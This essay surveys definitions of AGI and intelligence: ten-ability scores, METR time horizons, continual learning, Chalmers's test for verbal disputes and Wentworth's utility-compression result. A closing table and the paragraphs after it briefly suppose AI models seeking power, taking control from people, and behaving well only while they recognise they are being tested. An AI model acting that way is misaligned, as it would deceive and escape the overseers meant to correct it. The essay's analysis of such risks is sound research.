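*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." It divides these into ten abilities, following a widely used theory of human intelligence, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

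| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100 around the start of 2029. But three of the ten abilities hadn't improved at all, so extending each ability's trend separately gives no date for AGI.

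The result also depends on how one combines the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to adding them up. If one multiplied them and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because it scores zero on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

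*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with setting its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop the hard ones after seeing a system's results. But the paper finds the definition unclear about whether a system passes if it performs only when someone prompts it.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. This forecast is hard to check because in August 2026 the project's website still listed only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

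The ten-ability definition deliberately excludes economic value, which other definitions use as the criterion. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. A narrow product might meet that definition, and a system with all ten abilities might not.

### The length of a task

METR's time horizon measures an AI model's performance on software tasks. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

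METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that models usually finish several times faster than people. The contractors are also new to each project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

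*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It calculated that AI could do many month-long tasks within five years if this continued and the results carried over to real software work. METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At this rate, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 160-hour month in two doublings, or about seven months.

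Forecasters have tended to underestimate this measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative. LEAP's median expert gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Forum user tdko puts GPT-5's horizon at 80% success at 25 minutes, about a fifth of its usual horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, and the one-week figure is for 50% success, it can already do seven-hour tasks with 80% success.

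Estimates of long horizons are much less certain than estimates of short ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Better tests are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

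The time horizon may also grow steadily even if some doublings are much harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend to horizons of a month or a year must make an assumption about how hard those later doublings will be.

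### How one model can look near and far

GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a week when it can write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that without written reasoning it is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which is at least 60 times shorter. The tests used different tasks, so the ratio is rough, but a forecaster who defined intelligence as what a model can work out without writing would judge GPT-6 Astra to be much further from human ability.

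Results also depend on the type of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that need judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is harder to apply to such work because experts may disagree about the answer or need months to judge it.

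Results from ordinary workplaces point the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met its standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from models' scores on a capability index, which may account for some of the gap. Even a much smaller gap would matter to someone who uses the benchmark to predict when companies can replace their staff.

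### Ability without intelligence?

In August 2025, shortly before GPT-5's release, a LessWrong post argued that Claude models were more able than intelligent. The post defined "ability" as METR's time horizon and "intelligence" as solving new kinds of problems, which the writer measured with a home-made benchmark. OpenAI's models lay close to a straight line on a graph of the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models had longer horizons than OpenAI's models with similar problem-solving scores. The writer suspected that Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and advised readers not to judge the overall trend until GPT-5's result was known.

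GPT-5 came out less than four months after OpenAI's o3, and its time horizon was about one and a half times as long, which was close to the usual trend. Claude Opus 4 had a shorter horizon than o3, which on its own might have suggested that progress was slowing.

Later results give less support to the contrast between ability and intelligence. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which fits the idea that Claude was unusually good at programming. But by June, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's broader index with 162.5, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7. In July Claude Opus 5 was far ahead of GPT-5.6 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These results show that any weakness Claude had in solving new problems didn't last, though the writer's 2025 measurements could still have been correct, since they came from different tests.

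### Patel on continual learning

The forecasts in Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay "Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner" also depended on a definition. Patel argued that employees are valuable largely because they learn on the job, by building up context and correcting their mistakes. A language model doesn't improve this way, however good its first attempt is. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and leaving written instructions for the next. He gave even odds that AI could handle his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

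That December, Patel expected AI companies to announce some form of continual learning in 2026, but thought it might take another five to ten years for AI to learn on the job as well as people do.

Patel's premise has held up fairly well. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and in 2026 Oriol Vinyals of Google still said that models couldn't learn from experience. It is less clear that this weakness delays everything else. Even without continual learning, GPT-6 Astra can finish a software task that would take a person a week, partly because the model may need far less time and so has less to remember. Patel's dates are still in the future. If AI replaced the best AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, without learning as people do, he would have overestimated how much this ability matters, even though he was right that models lack it.

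Under the skill-acquisition definition, poor continual learning is a reason to think AGI is far off. Under the goal-achievement definition, it matters only if it stops a system from finishing its tasks. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a self-contained software project and a job where the important facts emerge over several months.

### Naming a task instead

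Some forecasters avoid these problems by predicting when a specific event will happen. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), LEAP prefers specific questions, such as when self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips, to vague claims about AGI. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

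Errors in a forecast are easier to see when the forecast is about a specific task. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. People could see that the forecast was wrong without deciding whether the agents were intelligent. A forecast for a well-chosen task is also more relevant to a threat model. If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, a date for automating that research is more useful than a date for AGI.

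However, some named events are hard to observe. No company is likely to face a choice between firing all its engineers and giving up AI, so outsiders would have to guess which it would prefer. In September 2026, METR used Claude Mythos 5.2 and questioned Anthropic about it. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain (METR, 2026).

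A forecast about one task is also of little use for predicting others. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of dangerous AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that could engineer a pandemic or carry out complex attacks on power grids. A government that planned only for the date when AI replaces programmers might prepare too late for either of these.

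## Which disagreements are only about words?

Forecasters who name a task instead of predicting "AGI" can check whether they still disagree once they stop using the disputed word. The same technique works for many kinds of argument. If no disagreement remains, the dispute was verbal, meaning that it existed only because the two sides used the word differently.

### Banning the word

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

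People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the word and its synonyms, then look for a remaining disagreement that would help settle the original argument if they resolved it. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can usually still argue about whether he held the knife, so their dispute is at least partly about facts. But in a dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, the parties may find nothing left to disagree about, because they accept the same facts about its size and orbit.

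Whether a disagreement is only about words depends on who is arguing. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is intelligent are having a verbal dispute if they accept the same test results but define "intelligent" differently. If one of them suspects that the chatbot had seen the answers in training, they disagree about what the results show. Agreement can also be merely verbal, since two forecasters who both expect AGI by 2035 may define AGI differently and so expect different events.

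When people argue about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions. Intelligence-1 could be the ability to predict, intelligence-2 the ability to achieve goals, and intelligence-3 efficiency in learning new skills. Both sides can then agree that GPT-4.5 had more intelligence-1 than o3 and apparently less intelligence-2. They may still disagree about whether more intelligence-1 leads to more intelligence-2, which is the factual question behind the scaling argument.

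Chalmers doubts that much depends on which of the three is really intelligence, beyond how people use the word. He would first ask what role the concept should play. The ability that explains why people dominate other species, for example, may not be the one that predicts which AI systems could escape human control.

The test can fail when a language has no other words for the subject. If "good" were the only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English and happens only with very basic concepts. "Intelligence" is unlikely to be one of them, since Legg and Hutter found about seventy definitions of it. "Better" may be one, which matters for Müller and Cannon's question of whether an AI that reflected on its goals would adopt better ones.

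Writers who warn of an intelligence explosion recommend the same exercise. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* names it after a party game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. The paper's example is the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two people can agree on the facts and still answer differently, because one uses “sound” to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean an experience in a brain.

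The article replaces "intelligence" with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is Yudkowsky's optimization power per unit of resources. The measure divides by resources because a gift of ten billion dollars would help someone achieve more goals without making them more intelligent. The article then says that its argument won't depend on anyone's preferred definition of intelligence.

A disagreement about the word "intelligence" is purely verbal only if every step of the argument still works when a new phrase replaces the word. One article attributes human dominance over other species to the ability to achieve goals in many environments, then divides that ability by the resources used to get a measure of efficiency. It doesn't follow that efficiency explains human dominance, since people also command far more energy and tools than other animals do. Replacing the word makes such gaps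 easier to see, but someone still has to check each claim again.

### Arguing over which concept to use

Some verbal disputes are worth having. A court may have to decide what counts as murder, and Chalmers notes that calling an act "torture" can change people's attitudes to it, even if everyone agrees about what happened.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe "metalinguistic negotiations", disputes in which each speaker uses a word in a particular way to argue, usually without saying so, that others should use it that way too. In a case invented by the philosopher R. M. Hare, a missionary calls meek people "good", and the islanders he meets use the word for people who collect scalps. Hare concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good", because they clearly disagree. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can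 mean different things by a word and still disagree about how to use it.

Some arguments about AI may be partly about how to use the word "intelligent". When Sutton says that language models aren't intelligent because they have no goals, he may also be recommending that researchers reserve the word for systems that learn from the consequences of their actions. If they did, more students and money might go to that kind of research. Sutton and his critics could drop the word and argue directly about which research to fund.

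But agreeing on a word doesn't settle what to do. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do* that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. Two officials could agree to call a model superintelligent and still disagree about whether to shut it down. They could also argue about the label only to keep their filing system consistent.

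### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Even when a dispute is only about a word, one use of the word can serve a purpose better than another. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* calls the whale a fish while knowing that it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers says the narrator needn't disagree with the biologist Linnaeus about anything except the word. But zoologists had good reason to adopt a narrower concept of fish, which Carnap called Piscis and which leaves out whales and seals, because it is more useful for stating general truths about animals.

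Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. It starts with a vague everyday concept and substitutes an exact one that people can use in most of the same situations. Chen compares definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four criteria, of which all but simplicity need some explanation:

- **Similarity to ordinary usage.** Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but nobody means that by the word.
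- **Exactness.** A dictionary definition that mentions the ability to "understand and learn well" fails, because "understand" is about as vague as "intelligence". Chen also wants terms that mean the same for people and machines. "Memory" doesn't, since one can install more of it in a computer.
- **Fruitfulness.** Chen looks for signs that a definition will help researchers to state general laws, such as whether anyone can test it, but says that only later research can show whether it was fruitful.

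Chen considers six candidate definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Prediction does well because it explains a lot and researchers can measure it. Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis combines prediction with the ability to benefit from it.

Chen wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether it compares two people or two AI systems. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but so would distinguishing the concepts, as Carnap did with probability.

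How fruitful a definition is also depends on which laws one hopes to find. The prediction definition is useful for stating that models with lower loss tend to score higher on benchmarks. The skill-acquisition definition is more useful for predicting which system will get past unfamiliar security software before anyone notices. Chen's combined definition could help with both, but anyone ranking systems by it would have to decide how to compare a system that predicts very well but gains nothing from it with a mediocre predictor that benefits from every forecast.

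### Are the definitions equivalent?

There would be less need to choose between the definitions if they were mathematically equivalent. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) seems to suggest this for prediction and goal achievement. It shows that anything that maximises expected utility can also be described as making the world easier to compress. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

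Wentworth uses the example of building a house. Suppose a builder gives four possible outcomes the utilities in the table. Raising 2 to the power of each utility gives 8, 4, 2 and 2. Dividing each of these by their sum, 16, gives the probabilities.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability in the model | Bits needed to encode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Frame without a roof | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
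| Pile of timber | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Empty plot | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

In every row, the number of bits is 4 minus the utility. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of producing a finished house and a 20% chance of leaving an empty plot, while another is certain to produce only the frame. The riskier plan has an expected utility of 2.6 and takes 1.4 bits on average to encode. The safe plan has a utility of 2 and takes 2 bits. A builder who wants the highest expected utility will therefore make the same choice as one who wants the shortest average code.

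The general formula is

−log2 P(x) = log2 Σ 2^u(y) − u(x),

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x, P(x) is its probability in the model, and the sum runs over every possible outcome y. The sum is the same whatever the builder does, so raising the expected utility by one always saves one bit. The translation also works in reverse, because the logarithms of a model's probabilities can serve as utilities. A reader's summary below the post adds that the proof assumes a finite number of possible states of the world.

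The average code length is the sum of the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and a term that measures how far the real probabilities are from those in the model. For the riskier plan, these are about 0.72 and 0.68 bits. An agent can therefore be described as making the world more predictable and more like its model.

But the model in this result describes what the agent wants, not what it expects to happen. The builder's model gives the house a probability of 1/2 because the builder wants one, even if the plot is empty and nobody has ordered any timber. Pretraining changes the model to fit a fixed text, whereas Wentworth's agent changes the world to fit a fixed model. The same formula measures success at both, but being good at one is no evidence of being good at the other, as with the imagined text predictor, which has low loss but has never changed anything.

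The result also leaves open which systems have goals. Every model corresponds to some utility function, so almost any process has a description of this kind. Wentworth notes that his definition can apply to a system with no separate part that does the optimising. A stone rolling downhill makes the world more compressible under a model that gives high probability to stones at the bottom. Deciding whether the stone has the goal of reaching the bottom requires asking whether it would get there by another route if someone built a wall in its way. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models inside agents doesn't settle which systems have goals either.

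### Six disputes without the word

The table applies Chalmers's test to six disputes about AI.

| Dispute | Restated without "intelligence" | Verdict | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a language model intelligent? | How well does it predict text, finish tasks and learn new ones? | Verbal between people who accept the same results | Separate scores for each ability |
| Does loss track danger? | After the same RL, are models with lower loss better at harmful tasks, such as breaking into networks? | Factual | Giving base models with different losses the same RL, then testing them on simulated attacks |
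| Do capable systems acquire goals? | Do models that finish more tasks also pursue outcomes that nobody assigned, from one job to the next? | Factual, once the parties also agree on what counts as pursuing an outcome | Comparing equally capable models that have had very different amounts of RL |
| Does power-seeking follow? | Would models that pursue such outcomes take control from people to achieve them? | Partly verbal, partly factual and perhaps partly moral | Tests that vary what a model gains by taking control and how much harm this does |
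| Will takeoff be fast? | If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, do monthly improvements grow or shrink? | Factual, once the parties agree on a unit | Running such a project for six months or more |
| When will AGI arrive? | When will an AI system first meet a particular written standard? | Verbal between people with different standards, factual between people with the same one | The date when a system meets each standard |

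Banning the word "intelligence" removes most of the argument about whether a language model is intelligent, but sometimes part of it remains. Sutton and Patel would still disagree about what to build next, and realists and pluralists would still disagree about whether one process explains performance on very different tasks.

Sutton and Patel also disagree about whether predicting the next word is a goal, so they would need to stop using the word "goal" as well. They could then ask whether the model would change the text to make it easier to predict, given the chance. Testers could find out by giving the model control over some of the text it will later have to predict.

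The dispute about power-seeking is the hardest to settle. Müller and Cannon's objection is the part that is only about words, and Carlsmith's version of the argument already avoids it. The factual part is hard to test safely. A model may recognise that it is in a test, and one that behaves well in a sealed network might behave differently if it had a real chance of gaining power. Good results would also be weak evidence about much more capable models.

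The takeoff experiment has a narrower limit. Even if monthly improvements grew for six months, the easy ones might run out in the seventh.

### A new name and a new yardstick

A government can change what it calls AI without changing which systems its rules cover. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which seems broad enough to include a spam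 filter.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. The new name alone does not change which systems the law covers, though a new definition could.

The name can still affect how people think about the technology. Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made it sound fake. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use the new one only for models at or near superintelligence. Trump and Lieu could agree about what every current model can do, so their disagreement looks like a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute over how words should be used.

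The meaning matters more if a law uses the word. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that progressive lawmakers planned to ban superintelligence. The word usually means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, but a ban that used it in the order's sense would apply to chatbots and perhaps spam filters, so any such law would need its own definition.

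A limit on perplexity, like the one OpenAI has proposed, would change which models a company may train without changing what anything is called. Such a limit could have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a cap on Anthropic's capability index could have ruled out o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Even if OpenAI stopped comparing perplexity to IQ, companies would still have to decide which of these models to allow.
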